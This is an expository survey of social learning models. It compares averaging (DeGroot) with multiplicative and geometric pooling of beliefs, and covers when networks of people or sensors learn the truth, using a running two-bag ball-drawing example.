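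When listening is mutual and people divide their attention equally, the condition is that nobody's share of all the links stays large as the group grows. If B is at the centre of 98 people who each hear only B, B's influence is 99/295, just over a third, and it would stay above a third if thousands more joined. Suppose the bag is yellow, 70 of the 98 draw yellow and 28 draw blue, and B draws blue. The group settles on a 49% probability that the bag is yellow, so B's one blue ball tips it towards the wrong answer despite the large majority of yellow draws.

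This group agrees quickly because the gaps between the outer members' beliefs halve each round. A line of 1,000 people takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to come close to agreement, but its eventual estimate is accurate because nobody has an influence above about 0.1%. Golub and Jackson stress that how fast a society agrees is unrelated to whether it is right.

Outside this equal-attention case, small groups as well as single people can keep a society from being wise. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone else gives it some attention, possibly through intermediaries, and they prove that a society is not wise if a group of limited size keeps a fixed degree of prominence as the society grows. For example, suppose the truth is 0, the members of such a group start at 1, and everyone else starts at 0. If outsiders give the group at least a tenth of their weight, they are all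 at 0.1 or higher after one round. The group might later lead them part of the way back, but not all of it, because enough influence to bring everyone back from 0.1 to 0 would also have been enough to pull everyone away from 0 at the start.

Even without prominent groups, crowds can fail to learn the truth when some groups get much more attention than they give, or when small groups pay too little attention to the rest of the world. Golub and Jackson compare their result with a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which Bayesians each act once, in sequence. In that model, a small group ruins learning only if it supplies all the information that infinitely many others receive. People who average their neighbours' beliefs are easier to mislead, because a small group can ruin learning if everyone pays it a little attention.

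The theorem applies to estimates that are right on average, which beliefs about the two bags are not. If the bag is yellow, 5/7 of a large crowd will start with a belief of 5/7 and the rest with 2/7. Their average is 29/49, coincidentally the same as in the line of three, and adding people never moves the consensus closer to certainty. The crowd would do better to average estimates of the share of yellow balls in the bag, with each person starting at 1 after a yellow ball and 0 after a blue one. If nobody's influence stays large, a big crowd then settles near 5/7 for the yellow bag and 2/7 for the blue one, so anyone who knows how the two bags were filled can tell which it is.

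The theorem also assumes that everyone has an opinion at the start. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption and lets opinions spread to people who have none. The weight of an opinion then depends on how much of the network it reaches before any other opinion does. An informed person can therefore have much more influence when surrounded by uninformed people than when their neighbours are already informed. A network that would be wise if everyone started with an opinion can end up giving weight to only a fraction of the opinions people start with.

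### Evidence that keeps arriving

In all these models, people get one piece of private evidence and then only share beliefs. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2011) studied people who receive a new signal in every round. Each person first applies Bayes's rule to their own signal, then averages the result with their neighbours' last beliefs. If A's belief is 5/7 and A draws a second yellow ball, Bayes's rule gives 25/29, or 86%. Averaging this with B's 5/7 gives A a new belief of 79%.

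This small change removes the need for balanced influence. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that in any strongly connected network, however small, everybody eventually learns the truth as long as the members' signals together are enough to identify it, even if no single member's signals are. If the bags differ in the size of the balls as well as the colour, and A can see only colours and C only sizes, A alone could never tell a bag of large yellow balls from a bag of small yellow ones, but through B both A and C will find out which bag it is. The result holds even if the most persuasive people are the worst informed.

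The influence weights help to explain why. Averaging by itself leaves the influence-weighted average of the group's beliefs unchanged, because s = sT. Private signals move it, on average, towards the truth. If the bag is yellow, a person who thinks yellow has probability one half and then draws a ball moves to 5/7 with probability 5/7 and to 2/7 with probability 2/7, an average of 29/49. The group's weighted belief in the true state therefore tends to rise in every round. Because it cannot exceed 1, the rise must die out, which happens only when new signals no longer change anyone's beliefs.

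Golub and Jackson's theorem and that of Jadbabaie and colleagues therefore apply to different situations. When each person receives only one signal, a group cannot correct an early mistake by talking for longer, so it matters who has influence. If signals keep arriving, new evidence eventually outweighs the mistake. This may take time, and Jadbabaie and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive people may lead the group away from the truth in the early rounds.

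Their model needs people to report exact probabilities. If people announce only their best guess, averaging becomes the majority rule, under which groups can get stuck on a wrong answer. As a middle course, people can share samples from their beliefs, so that someone who is 70% sure of the yellow bag says "yellow" 70% of the time and "blue" otherwise. *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning* (JafariNodeh, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie, 2024) reports that when people average such announcements with their own Bayesian beliefs, the group may never learn the truth.

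The bag example shows how that can happen. Suppose the three people in the line draw a new ball in every round from the yellow bag, but early bad luck has left them all nearly sure of blue, and all are saying "blue". A's draws typically multiply A's small belief in yellow by about 1.5 per round. But A gives half the weight to B's "blue" and treats it as complete certainty, which halves that belief. Overall, A's belief in yellow falls by about a quarter per round. People say "yellow" less and less often, and there is a real chance that nobody ever says it again. If B reported a small probability of yellow instead of a word, that probability would stay in the average and A's own evidence could build on it.

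JafariNodeh and colleagues got round this by having people keep the belief based on their own signals separate and count how often each neighbour has named each state, starting each count at one. With two possible states, a neighbour who has said "yellow" in six of eight rounds has a smoothed frequency of (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%, for yellow. People combine these frequencies with their private belief by multiplicative pooling instead of averaging. JafariNodeh and colleagues proved that everybody then learns the truth with probability one, again in a strongly connected network whose members can together identify the state.

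### Where the weights come from

The theorems show what follows from a given set of weights, but not why people would use those weights or keep them fixed. One reply is to derive averaging from axioms, and another is to find a setting in which a fully rational person would average. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak take the second approach in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), where people track something that keeps changing, using new private signals and their neighbours' latest estimates. If everyone responds as well as possible to everyone else, they all take weighted averages, with weights that are derived from the model rather than assumed. The weights stay constant because old information goes out of date as new information comes in, so each period is like the last.

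Even these Bayesians do not always learn well together. Dasaratha and colleagues show that a group responds well to change if each person's neighbours have sufficiently different kinds of private information. If everyone has the same kind, the group doesn't make the best use of it on any network. This defence of averaging also doesn't extend to a fixed fact, such as the colour of a bag, because Bayesians give new reports less and less weight as they learn more.

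The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Olivier Compte (2023), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, stay with fixed facts and ask which rule people would choose from a small family of simple ones. In every round, a person's new opinion is

(1 − γ) × last opinion + γ × [m × first opinion + (1 − m) × average of what the neighbours seem to say]

Here γ is the speed at which a person's opinion moves, and m is the weight they keep on their first opinion. When m is zero, this is DeGroot's rule, and when m is above zero, it is a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990 to explain lasting disagreement. People choose m and γ once, for use on many questions, to bring their long-run opinion as close to the truth as possible on average, given what others choose. Banerjee and Compte deliberately limit people to this small family of rules, because the best choice among all rules would be Bayes's.

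If people hear each other perfectly, everyone chooses m = 0, and they choose speeds that make the best use of the group's information. They can do this because a person who moves more slowly has more influence on the consensus. In the line of three, this can correct for B's position. If A and C put a weight of two thirds on their own belief and one third on B's in each round, while B went on averaging as before, all three would have an influence of one third. People do not need to know how precise the others' measurements are, as long as they adjust their speed to the precision of their own. So within this family, DeGroot's rule with well-chosen speeds is a sensible choice and not just a convenient assumption.

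That changes if people mishear each other in a consistent way, even slightly. Suppose A and B estimate a number by averaging their own and each other's last estimates, and A always hears B's estimate as one unit too high. A's estimate rises, which raises B's, which raises A's again. Both estimates drift upwards by a quarter of a unit per round, without limit. Banerjee and Compte proved that under DeGroot's rule this happens in any connected network for almost any set of persistent errors. Putting weight on first opinions stops the drift. A ends up 4.7 units too high if m is 0.1 for both people, and 2.2 units too high if m is 0.2.

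In equilibrium, then, everyone keeps some weight m on their first opinion. For small errors, m is of the order of the cube root of the error's variance. If that variance is a thousandth of the variance of first opinions, m is of the order of a tenth. This is because the errors accumulate to roughly the variance of a single error divided by m², and people set m to counterbalance this.

This answers only part of the objection about arbitrary weights. Banerjee and Compte's agents choose how far to trust their neighbours as a whole, but the weights on individual neighbours remain fixed. Choosing m and γ well is also hard, and Banerjee and Compte rely on learning or evolution to do it, without modelling either process. Their case against pure averaging is stronger than their case for any exact alternative, because rules that put too little weight on first opinions do badly when there are errors,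 whether or not people can find the ideal weight.

People put less weight on their first opinions than would be best for the group, because nobody considers how their own choice affects others. Each person who drops their own evidence leaves the others with more accumulated error and less independent information to learn from. When two close-knit groups are joined by a single link, too little weight on first opinions leads to strong agreement within each group and wide disagreement between them. Banerjee and Compte compare this to Republicans and Democrats in the United States, who mostly talk to people on their own side.

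## Theory of multiplying neighbours' beliefs

When people multiply their beliefs instead of averaging them, agreement makes them more confident, and after one round of reports the result is often exactly the Bayesian one. Multiplying takes no more memory than averaging. Problems begin in the second round, when the reports start to include evidence that people have already used.

### The formula and where it comes from

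Under multiplicative pooling, a person multiplies their own belief in a state by their neighbours' beliefs in it, each raised to a weight:

new belief in a state ∝ (own belief)^a × (one neighbour's belief)^b × (next neighbour's belief)^c × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The person does this for each state, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. On the log-odds scale, the products become sums and the powers become ordinary multiples:

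new log-odds = a × own log-odds + b × one neighbour's log-odds + c × next neighbour's log-odds + …

Suppose every weight is 1, and A and B have each drawn a yellow ball and report a probability of 5/7 that the bag is yellow. Multiplying their beliefs gives 25/49 for the yellow bag and 4/49 for the blue one, which scales to 25/29 for yellow, the Bayesian answer for two yellow balls. The answers match because the odds were 1:1 before the draws, so B's odds of 5:2 equal the factor by which B's ball should change anyone's odds. Multiplying by them therefore changes A's belief just as drawing B's ball would have.

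Multiplying neighbours' beliefs works if the evidence behind the reports is independent and everyone starts from 1:1 odds. With other starting odds, the plain product is wrong. Suppose the researchers pick the blue bag nine times out of ten, and A and B know this. One yellow ball moves the odds for the yellow bag from 1:9 to 5:18, so each reports about 22%. Multiplying the two reports gives 7% instead of the correct 41%, because the product counts the 1:9 odds twice. In *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016) have people divide each neighbour's belief by the prior belief that the neighbour started from, so that the priors don't accumulate however long people talk.

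The neighbours' reports need no extra weight for quality, because someone with strong evidence already reports a more extreme belief. With estimates of a number, however, listeners have to know how precise each measurement is, because a report that a well is 14 metres deep looks the same whether it comes from a good instrument or a bad one. In both cases, Rahimian and Jadbabaie work out the correct Bayesian response to the first round of reports and have people repeat it. This gives multiplication when people exchange probabilities. When they exchange estimates of a number, it gives averaging under certain conditions on the precision of everyone's signals.

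### Three people who multiply

In the line of three, A and B drew yellow balls and C drew blue. Beliefs are easiest to measure in balls, where one yellow ball adds 1 to the log-odds (0.92 on the natural scale) and one blue ball subtracts 1. Each person gives full weight to every report and to their own last belief, so they add the numbers they hear to their own.

| Log-odds of the yellow bag, in balls | A | B | C |
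|---|---|---|---|
| Own ball only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| After one round | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| After three rounds | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Bayesian answer from all three balls | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After one round, each person's number is correct given what they have heard. In the second round, A adds B's 1 to A's own 2 as if it were new evidence, the same double counting that took A to 94% in the earlier example. By the third round, B's total includes B's own ball seven times and each of the others five times.

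The three balls justify a 71% probability that the bag is yellow, but A is now at 99.6%, B at 99.8% and C at 97.5%, even though C drew a blue ball. Each further round multiplies everyone's log-odds by about 2.4, so a lead of one ball soon turns into near certainty.

Rahimian and Jadbabaie proved that in any strongly connected network where each person starts with one piece of evidence, everyone becomes certain of the state with the most total support, with each person's evidence weighted by their centrality. A person's centrality is proportional to the sum of the centralities of the people who listen to them. In the line, centrality is about 0.29 for A and C and 0.41 for B, so everyone becomes certain of yellow. If two states tie for the most support, everyone splits their belief equally between them and rejects the rest.

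The group can also become certain of the wrong state. Suppose B is at the centre of 16 people who each hear only B. Nine of them draw yellow, seven draw blue, and B draws blue, so the 17 balls favour yellow by one. But B's centrality is four times that of anyone else, so B's ball counts as four blue balls. This outweighs yellow's lead of two among the other 16 people, and everyone ends up certain of blue.

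If everybody hears and is heard by the same number of people, the centralities are equal and the group picks the state that the pooled evidence favours, but becomes far too sure of it. If A, B and C could all hear each other, they would all be at 1 after the first round, which is correct, but later rounds would take them to 3, 9 and 27. Rahimian and Jadbabaie compare this with group polarization, the tendency of groups to move to more extreme views through discussion, and they cite Daniel Kahneman's advice to collect each person's judgement privately before any discussion.

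The explosion stops if each person's weights add up to 1. With the same weights as in the averaging table, the three people take weighted averages of their log-odds, and their influences are again 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. They settle at 2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = 3/7 of a ball, or a belief of 0.597. Averaging the probabilities gave 0.592. The two results are close because all the beliefs lie in the middle of the scale, but the gap grows when somebody is nearly certain. For beliefs of 50% and 99%, the ordinary average is 74.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%.

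This version, often called geometric pooling, has the same shortcoming as averaging, because people who agree don't become any surer. Full weights are exact for one round but badly wrong afterwards, while weights that add up to 1 are stable but lose the extra strength of independent evidence. If everyone had equal influence, somebody who knew the size of the group could correct this. The group would settle at one third of a ball's worth of evidence, and multiplying by three would recover the correct answer. People in ordinary networks seldom know the size of the group or whether everyone has equal influence.

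### Bayes's rule in a simplified world

Sensible people might keep multiplying their neighbours' beliefs for too long because they are wrong about where the reports come from. Molavi and colleagues derive the multiplication rule from general requirements on how people combine beliefs. Other theorists assume that people apply Bayes's rule to a simplified version of the world.

Levy and Razin (2018), in *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, use a rule that agrees with Bayesian updating whenever the pieces of information are independent given the state. People who use it where sources overlap commit correlation neglect, which means treating related evidence as unrelated, with double counting as the extreme case. Levy and Razin find that the consensus in a society can then change over time and that beliefs can polarize, in contrast to work with DeGroot's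 rule. For example, if A, B and C all saw the same yellow ball and agree on a belief of 5/7, averaging leaves them there, but multiplying takes B to 94% in the next round.

In *Learning without Recall*, Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2015) model people who get a new private signal and hear their neighbours' beliefs in each round, but remember nothing else. In every round, they reason as a Bayesian would in the first round, assuming that each neighbour formed the reported belief from a prior and one private signal. They apply this reasoning correctly, but the assumption is false after the first round, because neighbours' beliefs then also reflect what they heard from others.

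Whether they learn the truth depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who hears whom. Each round multiplies the weight of old evidence by this growth factor. For the line of three, the factor is about 1.4, so after ten rounds a ball from the first round counts about 32 times as much as a new one. Fresh signals eventually outweigh early bad luck under the averaging model of Jadbabaie and colleagues, but they may never do so when people multiply their neighbours' beliefs.

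The factor is exactly 1 when people listen in a circle, with A hearing only C, B hearing only A, and C hearing only B. Each person drops their own last belief, adopts the belief of the one person they hear and updates it on their new ball. No evidence is lost, because someone else has already adopted each dropped belief, and no ball counts twice. Rahimian and Jadbabaie show that everyone in such a circle learns the truth, at a speed set by the average quality of the members' signals. In other strongly connected networks, people can get the same benefit by listening to only one randomly chosen neighbour in each round, so a person with a bad memory may do better by listening to fewer people.

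In a 2016 paper, Rahimian and Jadbabaie add a psychological explanation, in which people think hard about the first reports they hear, then repeat the same response out of habit. They connect this with Simon's bounded rationality and with the distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. They don't test whether people's habits form this way.

In *Locally Bayesian learning in networks* (Li and Tan, 2020), each person believes that their neighbours, and the links among those neighbours, make up the whole network. They remember every report, predict what each neighbour will report next, and treat any difference from that prediction as a new private signal that the neighbour has just received.

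In the line of three, A doesn't know about C. After the first exchange, A is at 2 and expects B to be at 2 as well, since B has heard about A's yellow ball. B reports 1. A concludes that B has just drawn a blue ball and moves down to 1. C, who expected B to be at 0, moves up to 1 by the same reasoning. Everyone now has the Bayesian answer, even though A is wrong about who drew the blue ball.

Li and Tan proved that this reasoning is correct in every round, for any set of signals, on one class of networks only, which they call social quilts. A social quilt is a tree of cliques, which are groups whose members all hear each other. Any two people in the same loop are directly linked, so nobody mistakes old information for new.

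The simplest case of failure is a ring of four people, P, Q, R and S, in which each hears the two people beside them and only P has drawn a ball. Q and S learn of the ball from P. R hears of it from both of them and counts two balls. Q and S each expected R to count one, so each takes the second for a new ball. P later hears of an extra ball from each of them and counts both as new. After four exchanges P counts their own ball three times, which is still far fewer than the 21 times under plain multiplication with full weights.

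If everyone keeps drawing balls, one such ring does no lasting harm, because every ball gets repeated at the same rate. With two or more rings, the number of copies grows exponentially, and early evidence can permanently outweigh later evidence. Li and Tan's example is a cube with a person at each corner. In terms of the two bags, suppose the bag is yellow, everyone's first ball is blue, and every later ball is yellow. Each person starts at −1. In each round they add one yellow ball of their own and three blue ones wrongly inferred from their neighbours, so they fall to −3, −5, −7 and so on. By their tenth report they believe in the blue bag at odds of about 36 million to one, though the group has drawn 72 yellow balls and 8 blue.

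Li and Tan had in mind the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. In Minnesota's Somali community, vaccination rates among children fell from 92% in 2004 to 43% in 2013. The cube may explain why official corrections might fail in a close-knit community, but it relies on a very unlucky start, and the paper doesn't test whether this happened in Minnesota.

Beliefs can also alternate for ever. Suppose Q and S in the same ring also hear each other. Both know that they learned of the ball from P, so they stay at 1. R doesn't know that P exists, counts two balls and expects Q and S to learn from each other and reach 2 as well. When they don't, R infers that each has drawn a ball of the opposite colour and goes down to 0. R returns to 2 in the next round and keeps alternating between 2 and 0, while P, Q and S are right throughout.

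*Cognitively-constrained learning from neighbors* (Li and Tan, 2021) ranks people by how far they think through what a neighbour already knew. A naive person treats every report as new, which is multiplication with full weights. A person one step up counts only the change since the neighbour's last report. A person with moderate ability also subtracts what the neighbour should have learned from reports they both heard. After three rounds in the line of three, the naive rule gives 6, 7 and 4, counting only changes gives 4, 3 and 2, and moderate reasoning gives the correct 1 for everyone.

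Moderate reasoning ability is enough for correct learning on every social quilt. Any network has a level of reasoning beyond which a person gains nothing by reasoning more deeply. Li and Tan found that this level is often low in real networks, and illustrated this with friendships in a high school. On many networks, people would need only one more step of reasoning to avoid double counting, so cognitive limits alone may not explain why they do it. Whether people take that step is a question for experiments.

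### The philosophers' debate

Philosophers have argued over the same two rules, but they ask how a reasonable person should respond to learning another person's credence, or degree of belief. The most popular shortcut is to average the two credences. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend multiplication with full weights, which they call Upco. They accept Bayes's rule as the correct standard, but it would require people to have opinions in advance about what anyone they might meet could believe. Upco is their heuristic for people who lack those opinions.

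One complaint against splitting the difference is that hearing the same opinions in a different order can lead to different conclusions. Suppose A, whose belief is 5/7, meets B, also at 5/7, and then C, at 2/7. A stays at 5/7 after meeting B, then drops to 50% after meeting C. If A meets C first, A drops to 50% and then rises to 61% after meeting B. Under multiplication, A ends at 5/7 in either order.

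Easwaran and colleagues put most weight on synergy, their term for two people's opinions supporting each other and leaving both more confident than either was before. They concede that this may look like a fault. Suppose A is 86% sure that the bag is yellow and meets someone who is 60% sure. Splitting the difference lowers A's confidence to 73%, while multiplying raises it to 90%. Multiplying is right if the other person has separate evidence, because whatever moved them from 50% to 60% is a further reason to think the bag is yellow, but wrong if both have seen the same balls and the other person has judged them more cautiously. Much of the philosophical literature on disagreement assumes that the two people share the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues don't, which explains much of why their conclusions differ from that literature's.

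Their rule agrees with Bayes's rule when a person is q/(1 − q) times as likely to report a belief q if the state is true as if it is false. The example of the two bags meets this condition, since a report of 5/7 means the ball was yellow, and a yellow ball is 2.5 times as likely to come from the yellow bag. Reports from a friend who habitually exaggerates don't meet it. Easwaran and colleagues offer variations of Upco for some such cases, but these take more work to use.

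*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on a result by Franz Dietrich that Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about an objective chance. Suppose nobody knows what share x of a bag's balls is yellow, and every share is equally likely at first. A draws three yellow balls and one blue, which gives a belief curve proportional to x³(1 − x). B draws one yellow and three blue, which gives x(1 − x)³. Upco multiplies the two curves to get x⁴(1 − x)⁴, the curve of someone who had seen all eight draws. If A and B average their curves instead, both end up less certain than before, although their combined evidence is twice what each had alone. *Updating on the evidence of others* also argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts.

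Another test of a pooling rule is whether people reach the same result if they update on evidence everyone sees before or after they pool their beliefs. Statisticians call rules that pass this test externally Bayesian, and Christian Genest studied in the 1980s which rules do. Suppose A is at 1 and C is at −1, and both watch someone draw a yellow ball, which adds 1 to each. If they pool with equal weights that add up to 1 and then count the ball, they get 0 and then 1. If they count the ball first, they are at 2 and 0, and pooling also gives 1. Multiplying with full weights fails the test, because pooling first gives 1 but counting first gives 2 + 0 = 2, which counts the ball twice.

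The result reverses if only A sees the new ball. Full weights then give a total of 1 in either order. Weights that add up to 1 give 1 if the neighbours pool before counting the ball, but only (2 − 1)/2, or half a ball, if A counts it first. With ordinary averaging of probabilities, the order matters in both cases. When both see the ball, for example, the result is 71% if they pool first and 68% if they update first.

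Dietrich and List hold in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that averaging probabilities may be justified as a procedure, for example to give each member of a committee an equal say, but not as a way to get at the truth. Geometric and multiplicative pooling can both be justified as ways to get at the truth, and the choice between them depends on the information behind the opinions as well as the opinions themselves. Roughly, geometric pooling suits people who share their evidence, and multiplication with full weights suits people whose evidence is private. Social learning is difficult because conversation turns private evidence into shared evidence, and people can't easily tell how far this has gone.

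Both of these rules have a drawback that averaging lacks. If one person gives a state zero probability, the product is zero and stays zero whatever evidence others have. In a strongly connected network, the zero spreads to everyone within a few rounds. If C says that yellow is impossible and A says that blue is impossible, anyone who hears both is left with zero for each bag and no belief at all. Ruling out a state is right if C has proof, such as a glimpse inside the bag, but it is a serious mistake if C is stubborn or has rounded half a per cent down to zero. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by assumption. Li and Tan, for instance, allow no signal that could rule out a state. Probabilities just above zero cause similar trouble, because someone who gives the yellow bag one chance in a million cancels out about 15 yellow balls.

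### Sensor networks

Engineers use the same rules for groups of sensors that must jointly identify what they are detecting. Limits on power, memory and communication, or privacy requirements, often prevent sensors from sharing raw data, so they exchange beliefs instead. In this setting the rule need not describe natural behaviour, and a designer can choose the weights.

*Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which each sensor updates its belief on its newest reading by Bayes's rule, then takes a weighted geometric average of its neighbours' updated beliefs. If the network is connected and the sensors can jointly tell the states apart, every sensor becomes certain of the true state. In a newer version, which the paper calls doubly non-Bayesian, each sensor also raises the evidence from its own reading to a power.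 A power below 1 discounts the reading, and one above 1 exaggerates it. These powers can correct for a sensor's position in the network. In the line of three, B has influence 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each, so if B raises the evidence from every ball to the power 2/3, all three people's evidence counts equally in the long run.

Scala and colleagues also object to the common practice of comparing such methods by how fast the belief in false states vanishes. Any method can score better on this measure if each sensor squares its final belief and rescales it. The belief in false states then vanishes twice as fast, but every sensor still picks the same state. The overconfident line of three would also score very well on this measure.

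They therefore look at how often sensors choose the wrong state. For two states with normally distributed readings, they derive an exact formula for the ratio of a sensor's error probability to that of a central Bayesian with all the data. One part of the ratio comes from the network and the other from the initial beliefs. Both error probabilities shrink towards zero, but the ratio never falls to 1. Old readings eventually spread evenly through the network, but the latest ones have not yet done so, so each sensor gives too much weight to recent data from nearby.

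Agents may also have an imperfect idea of the data each state produces. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019) compare this to rolling each of several labelled dice a few times, then identifying which one matches an unlabelled die. Each agent adjusts the evidence for the number of practice rolls and combines beliefs with its neighbours by a weighted geometric average. With limited practice, the agents' scores for each die settle at finite values, short of certainty. As practice grows without limit, the scores of the wrong dice go to zero.

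## Theorems on what each rule assumes and when it finds the truth

Molavi and colleagues wrote down general requirements, or axioms, on how a forgetful person combines beliefs, and then proved which formulas satisfy them. Averaging and multiplying can therefore be derived from axioms, although they can look like formulas that theorists chose because they are easy to work with.

In the model, everyone initially gives each state the same probability. In every round, each person combines their own and their neighbours' beliefs from the previous round, then uses Bayes's rule to update on a new private signal. The axioms restrict only how people combine beliefs.

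### The axioms

Under imperfect recall, a person's new belief depends only on their own and their neighbours' latest beliefs. In the line of three, a Bayesian A works out C's ball from B reporting 5/7 twice in a row. With imperfect recall, A would respond to B's second report the same way even if B's first report had been 94%.

A third bag, holding mostly green balls, helps illustrate the other axioms. Suppose A assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to the yellow, blue and green bags, and combines these with B's report, weighting both people equally.

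Label neutrality means that the names of the states do not matter. If A and B each swap their beliefs in yellow and blue, A's new beliefs in yellow and blue must swap too. Someone who gives more weight to reports favouring the yellow bag because they like yellow breaks this axiom.

Monotonicity means that if B becomes surer of yellow and no surer of any other bag, and nobody else's belief changes, A must become surer of yellow. A person who ignores a neighbour violates this condition. So does someone who adopts the median of three beliefs, because the highest can rise without changing the median.

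Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that A's new odds between two states depend only on the odds that A and the neighbours gave those two states before. For example, if A gives the yellow, blue and green bags probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, neighbour B might report either 30%, 60% and 10%, or 10%, 20% and 70%. In both cases, A thinks yellow is twice as likely as blue, and B thinks blue is twice as likely as yellow. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights gives A new odds of 1:1 between yellow and blue in both cases. Averaging gives yellow and blue 45% each in the first case but 35% and 25% in the second, so B's opinion of the green bag changes A's odds between the other two.

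Separability is a different kind of independence, in which A's new belief in a state depends only on what people believe about that state. Suppose B gives yellow 30% and splits the rest as either 60% blue and 10% green, or 10% blue and 60% green. Averaging gives A 45% for yellow in both cases. Multiplying gives 45% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Separability saves effort, because A can update a belief in the yellow bag by asking B a single question. The advantage of independence of irrelevant alternatives is that people get the same result whether they discard a state before or after they combine their beliefs. Averaging does not satisfy this condition in the second of B's reports about yellow and blue. If A averages first and then learns that the bag is not green, A's belief in yellow is 58%, but if both learn it before averaging, the result is 50%.

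### How the axioms lead to multiplication

With at least three states, multiplicative pooling is the only rule that satisfies imperfect recall, label neutrality, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof begins with imperfect recall and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which together make A's new log-odds of yellow against blue a function of the log-odds that A and the neighbours now give that pair. By label neutrality, the same function applies to blue against green and to yellow against green. Log-odds add up, so if B puts yellow one ball ahead of blue and blue one ball ahead of green, then B puts yellow two balls ahead of green. A's new log-odds must add up in the same way, so the function's value for two balls must be twice its value for one. The only continuous functions that add up in this way for all beliefs are weighted sums. Monotonicity makes the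 weights positive.

The argument relies on a chain of states, so it doesn't apply when there are only two. Suppose A cubes everyone's log-odds before adding them. With only a yellow and a blue bag, this satisfies all four axioms. Now add a green bag, and suppose the log-odds are one ball for yellow over blue and one ball for blue over green, which makes them two balls for yellow over green. Cubing turns these into 1, 1 and 8, but the last should be 2, the sum of the other two. Averaging also satisfies all four axioms when there are only two states, because the odds between the two bags then describe a belief completely. An experiment with two bags can compare the two formulas, but it cannot test the axioms that separate them.

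### How separability leads to averaging

If separability replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives, the only remaining rule is a weighted sum of the probabilities themselves, possibly plus a constant. A's new belief in yellow then depends only on people's beliefs in yellow, and label neutrality makes the function the same for every bag. Suppose everyone moves some probability from blue to yellow and keeps the same belief in green. A's belief in green doesn't change, so A's belief in yellow must rise by exactly as much as A's belief in blue falls, whatever the two beliefs were at the start. The function must therefore have a constant slope. This result also requires at least three states, because with two, a belief in yellow determines the belief in blue.

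DeGroot's rule sets the constant to zero. With three bags and a constant of 0.1, no bag's probability could fall below 10% before the next signal, and the weights would add up to 0.7. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the weights in an averaging rule can never total more than 1. Multiplicative pooling has no similar limit on its weights, so people who obey the first four axioms can still become far too confident.

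### How far a Bayesian differs

Molavi and colleagues proved that, on some networks, Bayesians satisfy all of the first four axioms except imperfect recall. The condition is that whenever one person's information can reach another by two routes with no intermediary in common, the second person also hears the first directly. The line of three people meets this condition, but the ring of four does not, because information about P's ball reaches R through both Q and S, and R does not hear P directly. When all listening is mutual, the networks that meet the condition are the social quilts of Li and Tan.

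If everyone knows the network and knows that the others are Bayesians, each person's log-odds on such a network are a weighted sum of past reports, plus the evidence from the newest signal. The weights depend only on the network. In the line, A's sum after the second exchange, in balls, is

(A's latest belief + B's latest belief) − (A's first belief + B's first belief) = (2 + 1) − (1 + 1) = 1

The latest beliefs of A and B both contain the two first beliefs, so A would count the first beliefs twice without the subtraction. This is why a Bayesian may put a negative weight on an old report. Someone with imperfect recall who uses the same weights on the latest beliefs leaves out the subtraction and ends up at 3 balls, as A did in the theory of multiplying.

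This is a good argument for regarding multiplicative pooling as Bayesian reasoning without memory, whereas averaging also departs from Bayes's rule in a second way. The argument is weaker on networks with certain kinds of loops, where Bayesian updating may not be a weighted sum. However, *Supplement to "A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning"* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that when signals are normally distributed, Bayesian log-odds are a weighted sum on any network, though the weights also depend on how precise the signals are.

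### When groups find the truth

The axioms do not specify the weights, which determine whether a group learns. As in the earlier theorem on averaging with new signals, Molavi and colleagues assume a strongly connected network whose members keep receiving signals that together identify the state.

The main condition is unanimity, meaning that people keep their belief when all their neighbours share it. For both rules, averaging and multiplying, this requires each person's weights to add up to 1. Everyone then becomes certain of the truth with probability one, as long as they do not stop listening too quickly, which constant weights always ensure.

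The reason for multiplication is similar to the one for averaging. Conversation leaves the group's influence-weighted log-odds unchanged, so each ball that B draws in the line of three permanently adds 3/7 of a ball's worth of evidence to that total. As draws continue, the evidence grows without limit and any single ball becomes a negligible part of it.

If weights add up to more than 1, early evidence can permanently outweigh later evidence, as it did in Li and Tan's cube. If the weights total 1.5, two rounds in which everyone draws blue make the group certain of the blue bag, even if every later ball is yellow.

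If the weights add up to less than 1, people eventually forget evidence as fast as they gain it. With a total of 0.5, a group that draws only yellow balls has evidence worth 1 ball, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never more than 2, which corresponds to a belief of 86%.

Molavi and colleagues proved both results for a much wider class of rules, in which a person scores each state by applying one function to everyone's beliefs in it, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. If doubling every belief in a state more than doubles its score, the group becomes certain of a false state with positive probability. If it less than doubles the score, nobody ever becomes certain of any state.

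According to the supplement by Molavi and colleagues, people who combine beliefs by multiplying them still learn the truth even if their weights don't total 1 at first, as long as the total is the same for everyone and converges to 1 quickly enough. A group could therefore give each of its first reports full weight, as Bayesians would, and later switch to weights that total 1.

### How quickly people may stop listening

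People can pay less attention to their neighbours over time and still learn the truth if this attention shrinks more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If it shrinks much faster, someone whose own signals cannot settle the question may never learn the truth, because they depend on what others pass on.

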